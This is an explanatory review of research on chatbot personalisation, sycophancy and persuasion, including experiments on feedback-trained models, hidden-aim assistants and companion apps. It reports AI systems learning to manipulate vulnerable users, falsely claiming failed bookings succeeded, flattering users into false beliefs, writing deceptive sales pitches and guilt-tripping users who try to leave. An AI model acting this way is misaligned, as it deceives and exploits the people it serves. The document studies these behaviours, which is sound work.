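In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models to win approval from simulated users, in settings that included therapy-style conversations and travel bookings. The models learned to encourage harmful habits and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Even when only 2 per cent of the simulated users were vulnerable, a model learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with the others. Using a second model to filter out bad replies during training sometimes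 helped, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

Language models played all the users in that study, so it shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not that it has done so in a product. A related but milder failure reached the public in April 2025. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company said the following month that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Early tests with users had looked good, which is to be expected if people enjoy flattery. OpenAI did not report that the model had singled out vulnerable users.

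Training a model to sell can have a similar effect. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained language models to write sales pitches that appealed to simulated customers. A 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. This happened even when the researchers told the models to be truthful.

A study with human participants, summarised in Schneier's *AI Chatbots and Trust* (2026), helps explain why approval is a poor guide. Participants rated sycophantic replies as more trustworthy than balanced ones and said they were more likely to return to the flattering AI, yet they found both kinds of reply equally neutral. In one example, a user asked about having spent two years telling a girlfriend they were unemployed when they weren't, and the model answered that this seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. A company that trained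 its model on ratings or return visits would reward such an answer.

*The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026) extends the concern beyond flattery. It proposes that the optimisation that makes chatbots useful may also give them traits that bypass people's normal checks on what they hear, even if nobody intends to deceive. This remains a hypothesis. It is also unknown whether any product on the market has learned to target vulnerable users as the models in the 2024 experiment did.

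### The Fake Friend Dilemma

All these routes depend on the user's trust. *The Fake Friend Dilemma* (Erickson, 2026) is named after a situation in which people trust an AI system that appears supportive while it pursues goals that conflict with their own. The resulting harms include covert advertising, political propaganda, behavioural nudging and surveillance. Erickson treats trust as a source of unequal power, because a system can undermine a person's autonomy while still seeming helpful.

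The mother with the sleep coach shows why this is a dilemma. If she tells it little, she gets generic advice, but if she tells it about her shame and her worst hours, the advice may improve while the company also learns when and how to sell to her. She can't tell whether the coach is honest from how helpful it seems, because a fake friend would also remember her children's names and ask how she slept. A history of helpful advice may even make it easier to sell to her later. Erickson's paper offers a framework for such cases but does not estimate how common they are.

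OpenAI argues that advertising can be open, useful and separate from the advice. People often use ChatGPT to compare options, and a relevant ad may show them something they would not have found, such as a product from a small business that struggles to get noticed. Even Salvi and colleagues, whose experiment shows how a chatbot can steer shoppers, think a chatbot could help people clarify vague preferences and find products that suit them.

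The company also argues that ads pay for free access. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026), its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, including people who cannot pay. Altman made a similar point in response to Anthropic's commercials, which he called dishonest. According to AIChief, he accused Anthropic of selling an expensive product mainly to rich people. Communicate cites consumer research in which roughly four in five respondents were willing to see ads in exchange for free access to AI.

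This is a good response to the charge of covert advertising, as long as the company keeps ads out of the chatbot's answers. The mother can ignore a labelled mattress ad below an honest reply, and if she can't afford a subscription, she is better off with the ad than without the chatbot. The same response is weaker against Erickson's worry about surveillance, because a label doesn't show which of the mother's earlier confidences helped to select the ad. OpenAI does let users ask why they are seeing an ad and delete the data it uses for advertising.

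Free access is also a stronger argument for showing ads than for personalising them. Ads can bring in revenue without using anyone's past conversations, although personalised ads may well earn more. OpenAI already lets users limit targeting to the current chat. Users on the free plan can also remove ads if they accept fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation.

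## Does personalisation make people easier to influence?

Many warnings about AI systems assume that knowing about people makes them easier to influence. A seller gains from personalising an ad or a coach's advice only if this is true. None of the coaching and wellbeing trials described earlier cleanly compared a personalised system with an otherwise identical one that knew nothing about its users, but several experiments on advice, politics and shopping did.

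### Five days of relationship advice

The most thorough test with a personal adviser comes from Google DeepMind. For *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to talk with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days, which produced 4,960 conversations. Google has a stake in the results because it offers its own personalised assistant, but the team registered its main questions and analyses in advance.

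Before the trial, everyone completed a long questionnaire about their personality, values, hobbies, goals and recent life events. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups. In the survey group, the chatbot received a summary of the person's answers, which Google's Gemini model had put into everyday language, so that a high score for neuroticism became "often worries or feels stressed". In the memory group, it received a growing summary of the earlier conversations. The control group's chatbot started afresh each day. Both personalised chatbots had instructions to use this information discreetly. If a user liked quiet places, for instance, the chatbot should recommend the library as a good place to study without mentioning the preference.

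Participants rated both personalised chatbots as much better tailored to them than the control (d = 0.67 with memory and 0.79 with the survey). The trial therefore had a fair chance of detecting any strong effect of personalisation on how people respond to an adviser.

Personalisation did not make people feel closer to the chatbot. Each day participants chose one of seven pictures of two circles, representing themselves and the AI, with more overlap in each successive picture. Over the five days the survey group averaged 4.22, the memory group 4.18 and the control group 4.16. The confidence intervals make it unlikely that personalisation added more than about a third of a step on this scale.

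To measure over-reliance, the researchers ended the last session by asking participants to list up to 20 uses for a paperclip, with a bonus available for each one that would really work. An assistant window offered 20 suggestions, half of them plausible, such as resetting a router, and half supposedly impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. The personalised groups copied hardly any more of the impossible ones, an estimated 0.12 more with memory and 0.17 more with the survey. The upper limit of both confidence intervals was little more than half a suggestion. This is an odd test of a personal adviser because everyone saw the same suggestions, which had nothing to do with relationships. Some of the "impossible" uses, such as weighing down paper, are also debatable.

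The memory group did accept about half a *plausible* suggestion more on average than the control group (d = 0.17, p = 0.027). The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if memory had no effect. This is weak evidence because the researchers hadn't planned this comparison and didn't correct for the others they ran. Accepting a workable idea was also sensible, since each one earned participants ten cents. At most, the result hints that people take suggestions a little more readily after talking to an assistant that remembers them.

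Personalisation at first made participants less willing to follow the chatbot's relationship advice. After each session, they rated on a seven-point scale whether they would act on the advice. On the first day, the survey group's ratings were about 0.4 points below the control group's, and the memory group's were about 0.3 points below. The paper reports these gaps as d = −0.41 and −0.35, but its standard deviation excludes stable differences between people. By the usual definition, both would be closer to −0.25.

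Akbulut and colleagues suggest that advice may seem presumptuous when a chatbot appears to know too much too soon. That can't fully explain the gap, because the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. At that point it differed from the control version only in its instructions, which the researchers acknowledge may account for the gap. Willingness to act on the advice then rose in every group, and fastest in the survey group. By the fifth day, the estimated gap had shrunk to less than 0.2 points for the survey group and about 0.25 for the memory group. These analyses were also exploratory.

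Memory may have led people to disclose more. All three groups reported increasingly intimate conversations, with no significant difference between them. But the researchers also had a model count the feelings, opinions, experiences and personal facts in what people typed. That count grew by about 0.16 a day in the control group and 0.25 in the memory group. Over the whole trial it averaged 3.34 with memory and 3.04 without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance after correction. If the difference is real, a company that profits from user profiles would have a reason to add memory, since users would tell it more without feeling that they had.

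Only one of the planned comparisons showed a significant difference between a personalised group and the control group after correction. At the end of the trial, people in the survey group were more comfortable asking an expert such as a therapist for advice than people in the control group were (d = 0.29). People in the other two groups had become less comfortable asking other people over the five days. Akbulut and colleagues speculate that a chatbot working from a questionnaire feels more like a machine, so people are less inclined to let it replace a human. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they regretted sharing information or how creepy they found the chatbot.

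Most of the changes occurred in every group. As the week went on, people felt closer to the chatbot, thought it more competent and useful, and disclosed more to it. By the end they were more comfortable asking it for advice than a friend. The researchers attribute this to repeated exposure, but the trial had no group that didn't use the chatbot. The topics also changed, from an ideal relationship on the first day to a past hurt on the fourth, which could explain some of the extra disclosure. About a tenth of those who started dropped out, and the analysis covers only people who finished. Still, for the woman with the sleep coach, the result suggests that talking to it every evening may do more to build her trust than anything it remembers about her.

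### An assistant that argued against the experts

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested tailoring in an assistant instructed to persuade, whereas the chatbot in the DeepMind trial was meant only to help. The researchers told 407 people in the United Kingdom about a fictional city that planned to build a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve that budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had undisclosed instructions to argue that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterwards, they made the decision and rated their confidence again.

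The assistant used the same counterarguments with everyone. For half the participants it explained them through the person's job, studies or hobbies, and announced that it was doing so. Half of each group also got a warm version, which praised their questions and added emojis. Average confidence in the experts fell by these amounts, in points out of 100:

| | Neutral tone | Warm tone |
|---|---|---|
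| No reference to the person's background | 11.5 | 4.0 |
| Explained through the person's background | 4.4 | 8.2 |

The assistant was most persuasive when it used a neutral tone and did not refer to the person's background. Adding background references while keeping the tone neutral reduced its effect by about 7.6 points (confidence interval 1 to 14), after adjustment for differences between participants. A warm tone without those references reduced the effect by a similar amount. An assistant with both features was not significantly less persuasive than one with neither.

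Yazan and colleagues offer several explanations but tested none of them. Tailoring and praise may have signalled an intent to persuade and made people wary, as Friestad and Wright's model predicts. The references and analogies also added about 21 words to each answer but no information about the budget, which may have diluted the arguments. Personal remarks may also have seemed out of place in a neutral reply but natural in a friendly one, which would explain why the two features together did less harm than either alone.

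The decisions did not follow the same pattern as the ratings. Of the 291 people who initially approved the budget, 57 per cent rejected it after talking to the assistant, and the share was between 54 and 60 per cent in all four versions. Of the 116 who initially rejected it, fewer than 10 per cent switched to the experts' side. People who rated themselves as more familiar with AI terms were more likely to end up on the assistant's side, although they considered it less honest and impartial.

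Participants may have been easier to influence because the flood barrier was imaginary and they had nothing to lose. The experiment also had no group that talked to an impartial assistant, so it can't show exactly how much of the shift came from the hidden instructions. Still, the lopsided switching suggests that an assistant with an undisclosed aim can influence people without knowing anything about them.

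### The dispute over tailored messages

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) ran four studies with 1,788 people. They used early versions of ChatGPT and its underlying model, which companies have since replaced several times, to write ads and political appeals suited to particular personalities or moral values. One prompt asked for an iPhone ad for someone "reserved and quiet". Of the 33 effects they tested, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. Telling people that an AI had written the ads for different personalities did not detectably change the result.

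Most of these tests compared messages written for different kinds of people. Extraverts preferred the extraverted iPhone ad to the introverted one, but that could be because the matching ad attracted them or because the mismatched one put them off. Only the last study compared tailored ads with generic ones. Matz and colleagues invited back 297 people whose personality scores they already had, and ChatGPT wrote ads based on each person's most distinctive trait. Participants found the tailored ad for a weekend in Rome slightly more persuasive than a generic one (d = 0.16) and said they would pay $58 more for the trip (d = 0.19), though the researchers did not ask anyone to spend real money. The differences were smaller and not significant for a pair of trainers.

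*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no evidence that tailoring political messages made them more persuasive. GPT-4 wrote short messages about digital privacy, sanctions on China, support for NATO and renewable energy, tailoring some of them with up to nine facts about the participant, such as age, education and party. Compared with a control group, the tailored messages shifted opinion by an average of 4.8 percentage points and the generic ones by 6.2, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.226). Giving the model more facts made no detectable difference either. The researchers concluded that the persuasive power of such models may lie in their generic messages.

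Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who co-wrote the advertising studies, objected in a published letter that GPT-4 had barely tailored the messages, and that simple demographic facts were a poor basis for tailoring compared with psychological traits. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agreed that the tailoring was weak. In their own data, people who read a message written for them were only about 4 percentage points more likely than readers of a generic one to think it would appeal to someone somewhat similar to themselves. But they called the complaint about demographics puzzling, because age, race and party strongly shape political views and are also what real campaigns know about voters. They added that they had never ruled out gains from tailoring with better models or richer data.

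Tailoring did better in live debate. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans argue online for about ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4. Each participant received a topic, such as school uniforms, and a side to defend regardless of their own view. In some debates, the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

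When GPT-4 had those six facts, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent were 81 per cent higher than in debates between two people who knew nothing about each other (confidence interval 26 to 161 per cent). This means that when the personalised GPT-4 and a human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64 per cent of the time. Human debaters who received the same facts did no better than those who did not.

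The 81 per cent figure combines the effect of using an AI with the effect of personalising it. Without personal information, GPT-4 had odds 22 per cent above the human baseline, which was not a significant difference. Dividing 1.81 by 1.22 gives about 1.5, so personalisation itself raised the odds by about half. That comparison only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04), with 150 debates in each group. It is still the clearest gain from personalising a conversation in the work covered here.

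Later political studies have mostly supported Hackenburg and Margetts. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither customised messages nor interactive conversations were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. In a much larger 2025 study of about 77,000 people, Hackenburg and other colleagues personalised arguments in several ways, including through prompts and extra training. According to Akbulut and colleagues, this had a small effect compared with changing the model's size, its training or its rhetorical strategy, while Yazan and colleagues describe the personalisation as ineffective.

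### Why the results differ

Researchers disagree partly because they compared tailored messages with different things. Hackenburg and Margetts showed one group messages that GPT-4 had tailored to the wrong characteristics. On NATO, these messages moved opinion by only 1.0 percentage point, compared with 5.6 for correctly tailored messages and 8.4 for generic ones. On this issue, personalisation looks powerful when compared with incorrect tailoring, but it had no advantage over the generic message, which a campaign could send to everyone with less effort. Most of the tests by Matz and colleagues were closer to comparing correct with incorrect tailoring, so we can learn little from their 20 significant effects about how much a seller would gain by switching from generic to tailored ads.

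A study with no unpersonalised group can also be misleading. Yazan and colleagues describe a series of election experiments by Lin and colleagues in which a post hoc analysis identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. When Lin's team ran a further experiment with an unpersonalised group, it found no significant difference.

It also matters whether the system tailors the argument or only its presentation. Suppose the tired mother works in a bank. A coach could tell her that lost sleep is like a debt that gathers interest, or it could point out that she snaps at her children on the mornings after short nights. The banking analogy only changes how a general argument is presented, whereas the remark about her children gives her a reason she already cares about. The flood-barrier assistant tailored only its analogies, because Yazan and colleagues kept the arguments the same for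 everyone. They cite another study in which matching explanations to people's own criteria for a decision increased agreement with an AI's advice in two of three tasks.

Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful difference in writing style between GPT-4's personalised and unpersonalised arguments. They suspect that the personalised arguments persuaded people by raising different issues, but did not establish this. This may also explain why tailoring helped ads for Rome but not ads for trainers. An ad for a city can emphasise nightlife to one person and quiet museums to another, while an ad for trainers has fewer features to choose from.

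People's existing opinions probably matter as well. In the debates, the personalised GPT-4 had a statistically significant advantage over human opponents on topics where people held weak or moderate views, but not where they held strong ones. The estimate for the strong-opinion topics was still 64 per cent higher odds, with a confidence interval from 15 per cent lower to 216 per cent higher, so the experiment was too small to show that tailoring fails there. Weak opinions can't be enough to make tailoring work, because it didn't help with the flood barrier, which was new to everyone.

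The studies also measured different things. Matz and colleagues mostly asked people how persuasive they found an ad, and the effects on how much they would pay tended to be smaller. When each person saw only one iPhone ad, for example, matching it to their personality improved their rating of it but had no significant effect on the price they would pay. In the flood-barrier experiment, tailoring changed people's confidence but not their decisions. Ratings alone can therefore overstate how much a tailored message is worth to a company, which cares about purchases.

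The length of exposure may also matter. An ad takes under a minute to read and the debates lasted about ten minutes, but users may talk to a coach for months. In the DeepMind trial, the survey group was initially reluctant to take advice, but this faded within days, so a single-session experiment might measure personalisation when people are least receptive to it. None of these studies lasted long enough to show whether a personalised adviser eventually becomes more influential than one that isn't personalised.

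Tests on simulated people find a larger effect of personalisation than most human trials do. In *Ψ-Bench*, by Han, Du and colleagues (2026), ten language models tried to change the minds of simulated users in a debate. Giving the models the user's full profile raised their persuasion scores by 18 per cent on average. But another language model played each user by following that profile, so a persuader with access to it could in effect read the user's instructions. The model that played the users also judged how far they had moved. Real people are harder to predict from a list of their traits, and the list may omit much of what would persuade them.

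### Honest and dishonest advisers

The null results from DeepMind apply to a chatbot designed to help users. The researchers told it to let users guide the conversation and to work only from what users had stated, without guessing at anything else. In a pilot with 119 people, the chatbot had sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation, so the researchers instructed it not to do this in the main trial. These were good precautions for people discussing real relationships, but they also removed behaviour that a manipulative system might use.

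That leaves open the case that worried El-Sayed and colleagues, where personalisation is combined with manipulation. Suppose an honest coach mentions its company's evening course, and 10 out of 100 users buy it whether or not the coach has a profile of them. A coach with hidden instructions to sell might persuade 20 out of 100 without a profile and 32 with one, because it can use the profile to choose whom to shame and when. Personalisation would then raise the dishonest coach's sales by 12 percentage points without changing the honest coach's. Researchers who tested only the honest coach would correctly report that personalisation had no effect, but they would miss its effect on manipulation.

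The flood-barrier experiment comes closer, since its assistant had an undisclosed aim. But it used people's jobs and hobbies to explain its points, and didn't use their fears or disappointments to pressure them. Akbulut and colleagues raise another untested combination, in which a sycophantic model uses information about a person's outlook to give advice that flatters that outlook. Later sections cover tailoring to bodily signals and an experiment called PUPPET, which compared personalised and generic versions of a chatbot with a hidden aim.

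An average can also hide harm to a few people. In the simulations by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, the model singled out the vulnerable 2 per cent of users. In a trial the size of DeepMind's, 2 per cent would be six or seven people in each group. If personalisation made each of them two points more willing to follow bad advice, on a seven-point scale, the group's average would rise by only 0.04 points, far too little for the trial to detect.

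## Do emotional tailoring and emotional appeals make people less critical?

Most of the personalised chatbots in the previous section used facts such as a person's job, age or politics. A chatbot can also target the user's emotions by adjusting its tone to their mood, speaking warmly, taking their side in a quarrel, or sounding hurt when they want to leave.

Few experiments directly measure how carefully people check what a chatbot tells them. Researchers usually record what people believe afterwards, how long they keep talking or what they choose. These outcomes need to be separated because a chatbot's plea to stay may keep someone talking for another minute without changing what they believe.

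### A chatbot that reads the body

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026, *Sensed but Not Told*) tested whether a chatbot becomes more persuasive when it secretly receives signals from the user's body. The 24 participants wore a virtual-reality headset with built-in sensors for heart rate and pupil size. Each chose four topics on which they held a clear opinion, from subjects such as education and the cost of living. They then spoke aloud with GPT-4 Turbo about each topic for six to eight minutes, while it argued the opposite side.

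In two of the four conversations, the model received figures showing how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied since its last message, along with instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and never mention the signals. In the other two it had neither the figures nor those instructions, but the headset looked the same in all four.

During the first two conversations, participants did not know the chatbot could use their signals. They rated its persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 on average when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not. The difference of 1.42 points is large (confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17), but even the higher rating is slightly below the middle of the scale.

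Over all four rounds, people's beliefs also moved towards the chatbot's position more often in conversations with sensing (25 of 47, or 53 per cent) than in those without it (12 of 46, or 26 per cent). The average shift was 0.57 points larger with sensing on a seven-point scale, but the confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 1.07, so the true effect could be very small.

This doesn't show that the chatbot read anyone's emotions correctly, because it always received the signals together with instructions to use them. In a preliminary test that separated the two, judges saw signs of adaptation to emotion in 251 of 252 judgements when the model had both, compared with 38 when it had only the instructions and 7 when it had only the signals. The model evidently needed some signal data to react to, but the data may only have prompted it to write in a different style. With sensing on, 68 per cent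 of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92 per cent with sensing off. A chatbot that asserts more and asks fewer questions might be more persuasive with any user. Giving the model another person's heart rate would help to separate the two explanations, since a change of style would still make it more persuasive but real tailoring would not.

Halfway through the session, the experimenter told participants about the sensing. Their ratings of the chatbot then fell sharply, and the advantage from sensing shrank to 0.33 points and was no longer statistically significant. Some of the fall may reflect the order of the conversations, because the announcement always came at the same point. Participants' opinions shifted about as much after the announcement as before it. One participant knew that the chatbot was using the signals but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

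The tired mother from the earlier examples might wear a wristband that sends her heart rate to her sleep coach. She would have agreed to this to sleep better, and she couldn't easily tell if the coach also used the data to decide how to pitch a course.

### What warmth does to a chatbot's answers

Many developers train their chatbots to sound friendly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, investigated how this affects accuracy. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They then trained five language models further on the rewritten replies and compared each warm model with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

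Warmth training raised the probability of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on medical questions. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but the lower 7.4-point average comes from the main analysis. The original models answered between 4 and 35 per cent of questions wrongly, depending on the task, so the added errors were substantial.

The warm models' disadvantage grew to 11.9 points when the researchers added a sentence in which the user expressed sadness, and shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration or deference. Expressions of anger, happiness or closeness to the chatbot made no significant difference.

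Warm models were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. When users stated a false belief with their question, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher when the message was also emotional. In the paper's example, a user who feels down about everything says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one expresses sympathy and tells them they are right.

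People often express low mood and a false belief in the same message to a wellbeing coach. Suppose the mother types, "I feel awful tonight. A few glasses of wine help me sleep better, don't they?" Alcohol may help her fall asleep, but it tends to disturb sleep later in the night. Because her message combines both, a coach trained for warmth would be more likely to agree with her.

Several checks suggest that warmth itself was responsible. When three of the models were trained on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, they did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the gap to 7.0 points. All but the smallest warm model did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without further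 training, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

No users took part in this experiment, so it measures the accuracy of the advice, not whether people believed it. The five models date from 2024, and companies with more elaborate training may avoid the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warm makes it less accurate. They suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists.

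Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, asked whether the problem comes from warmth or from the training examples. They found that warmth training also made models easier to trick into producing harmful material, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found no such effect on a standard test. Cheung and Yang propose rewriting the examples so that the user is disagreeable and the chatbot stays warm while calming things down. If better examples can solve the problem, companies have less excuse for offering a friendly coach that gets its facts wrong.

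### When a chatbot takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how agreement affects the people who receive it. This is the research on flattering replies that Schneier summarised. The team first tested 11 widely used models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models still endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51 per cent of cases on average. The Decoder describes one writer who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply said that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

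The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the writer of such a post, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot set either to take their side or to challenge them.

After the live chats, people whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about 1.0 point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than people whose chatbot challenged them. They were also about 0.5 points less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The differences were larger in the imagined conflicts, at 1.6 to 2.1 points for being right and 1.0 to 1.3 for making amends. People probably have firmer views about their own quarrels than about a stranger's, which would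 make those views harder to change.

These results cover only beliefs and intentions, since nobody checked whether participants later made peace. The closest measure of behaviour was a letter that participants wrote to the other person. In an exploratory analysis of the letters, 75 per cent of participants who had received a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received an approving one.

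Because the experiments had no neutral comparison, they show how the effects of approving and disapproving replies differed, but not how much of the difference came from approval making people more stubborn and how much from disapproval making them more contrite. Cheng and colleagues tried to write neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. In the live chats, the model also received only one side of each conflict, and some of the people it supported may well have been right.

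Participants were less critical of the chatbot that agreed with them, as Schneier's summary indicated, though the differences were modest. They rated its answers 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted it 6 to 9 per cent more, and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Some described it as "objective" or "fair" when it had merely repeated their own view. Its approval also had a stronger effect on people who thought it was objective. The approving replies were less likely to address the other person's point of view, which may help explain why people became surer of themselves.

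One of the experiments also varied the tone, with half of the replies warm and human-like and the rest neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Telling participants that the reply came from a person or from an AI made no significant difference to these judgements either, although they trusted the supposed human more.

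This result is compatible with the findings on warmth training because the two studies tested different things. Cheng and colleagues changed the chatbot's tone but kept its verdict the same, while Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to sound warm and found that their verdicts changed too. Together, the results suggest that a warm chatbot misleads people mainly by agreeing with them more often, rather than by lowering their guard with friendly wording. Neither team tested in a single experiment both whether warmth makes a chatbot agree more and whether that agreement misleads people.

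Suppose the mother tells her coach that she shouted at her son over a lost shoe. A kind reply could say that exhaustion makes everyone short-tempered and that he would probably appreciate an apology in the morning. Another, equally kind reply could say that any parent would have shouted. Going by these results, the second reply would make her less likely to apologise, and she would probably rate it higher.

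### Saying goodbye to a companion

Companion apps have a commercial reason to keep people talking, and some users say goodbye before they leave, which gives the app a chance to keep them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports that between 11 and 23 per cent of conversations in its data from three chatbots contained a farewell. The share was higher in longer conversations and exceeded half in some of the longest.

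The researchers then tested six popular companion apps with 200 farewells each. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of a short chat, the researchers sent a stock phrase such as "I think I'll log off now", and two of them classified the app's reply. No ordinary users took part, although the paper calls these 1,200 "real farewells". The researchers found emotional manipulation in 59 per cent of replies from PolyBuzz, 57 per cent from Talkie, 31 per cent from Replika, 26.5 per cent from Character.ai and 13.5 per cent from Chai, an average of 37.4 per cent across the five apps. They found none in replies from the sixth, Flourish, the wellbeing app discussed earlier.

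The manipulative replies used six tactics. The most common was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, which 34 per cent of the replies did. Others claimed that the chatbot would suffer if abandoned (21 per cent), pressed the user to answer a question (20 per cent), or hinted at something the user would miss (16 per cent). In 13 per cent, the chatbot described physically holding the user back or implied that they needed its permission to leave. The sixth tactic was to carry on as if the user had not said goodbye.

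This audit shows what the apps did but not why. A company may have written the behaviour into the app's instructions, or the model may have learned it in training. On Character.ai, users create the characters, so some of the clinginess may come from the users. The result for Flourish at least shows that a companion app can let people leave.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work in experiments on people. The paper's abstract mentions four experiments, but the text describes three, with 3,458 American adults in total. In the main one, 1,161 people talked to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Jessie replied with a polite farewell or with one of five manipulative messages taken from the audit. Participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a similar exchange with an imaginary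 app and rated how much they would want to stop using it. The table gives the averages.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds in the chat | Extra messages sent | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or polite farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint at "one more thing" to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
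| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the polite farewell did. The abstract's claim that they increased engagement "by up to 14×" refers to the number of messages, which rose from a very low base. The most effective tactic added less than a minute and a half to the time people stayed.

In much of this extra conversation, people were trying to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had replied. In 75 per cent of them the participant repeated that they were going, and in 43 per cent the participant was polite. One participant responded to the message about grabbing their arm by offering to talk again "after 8:00 pm EST". People seem to follow the manners of human farewells even with a program, and some may have felt obliged to reply because they were being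 paid to take part.

The team also asked participants how they felt when they read the reply. Curiosity helped to explain why people stayed after the hint. Anger helped to explain why they sent more messages after all five tactics, but not why they spent more time, which is consistent with short retorts such as "weirdo...". Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects. The researchers had doubted that guilt would matter much after 15 minutes with an unfamiliar companion. A guilt trip might work better on someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year, but the experiment didn't test this.

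A further experiment with 1,160 people used only the hint, and the effect was the same after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. The hint made people more curious but didn't make them expect to enjoy the conversation more. On Noggle's account, a hint like this is manipulative if it leads to nothing worth staying for, because the curiosity then doesn't fit the situation.

The last column of the table suggests that companies will lose customers over some of these tactics but not others. Pleading, demanding and grabbing put participants off the app, and they thought a company was more deserving of a lawsuit if its chatbot pleaded or grabbed. The hint kept people longest and had no detectable downside for the company. Participants rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, so recognising a tactic did not necessarily make them want to leave the app. However, they were reacting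 to a few lines about a made-up company, and real customers may be more or less forgiving.

The experiments measured how long people stayed and how many messages they sent. They didn't test whether people who stayed became more willing to believe the chatbot or buy something from it. A companion chatbot that delays a user's bedtime by 90 seconds does her little harm, unless it does so each time she tries to leave or uses the extra time to sell her something.

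### Do emotional appeals change what people choose?

There is less evidence on choices than on ratings, and much of it shows no clear effect. In two studies published in 2025 and 2026, Hüseyin Uğur Genç and colleagues had chatbots discuss charitable giving. One study varied the chatbot's emotional language, and the other varied the personality its wording expressed. According to Wei and colleagues, these changes affected people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change their decisions about donating. Similarly, a warm tone affected ratings more than decisions in the flood-barrier experiment, and comforting words brought no consistent benefit in the diet trial.

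A small study of voices suggests the opposite. In *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 36 people listen to artificial female voices in Mandarin Chinese during shopping and question-answering tasks. The researchers varied qualities such as authority, friendliness, emotion and urgency to steer people towards a particular option. An authoritative voice raised the share choosing that option from 23 to 77 per cent in question-answering and from 3 to 62 per cent in shopping. Friendly and emotional voices often worked best in moderation, while exaggerated urgency could provoke resistance. Participants often failed to notice the manipulation.

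The reported increase of more than 2,000 per cent in the shopping result is so large mainly because the starting point was only 3 per cent. The sample is too small to show how strong the effect would be in ordinary use. The most striking results came from authority, which is not an emotional appeal, and the study did not tailor the voices to each listener's mood.

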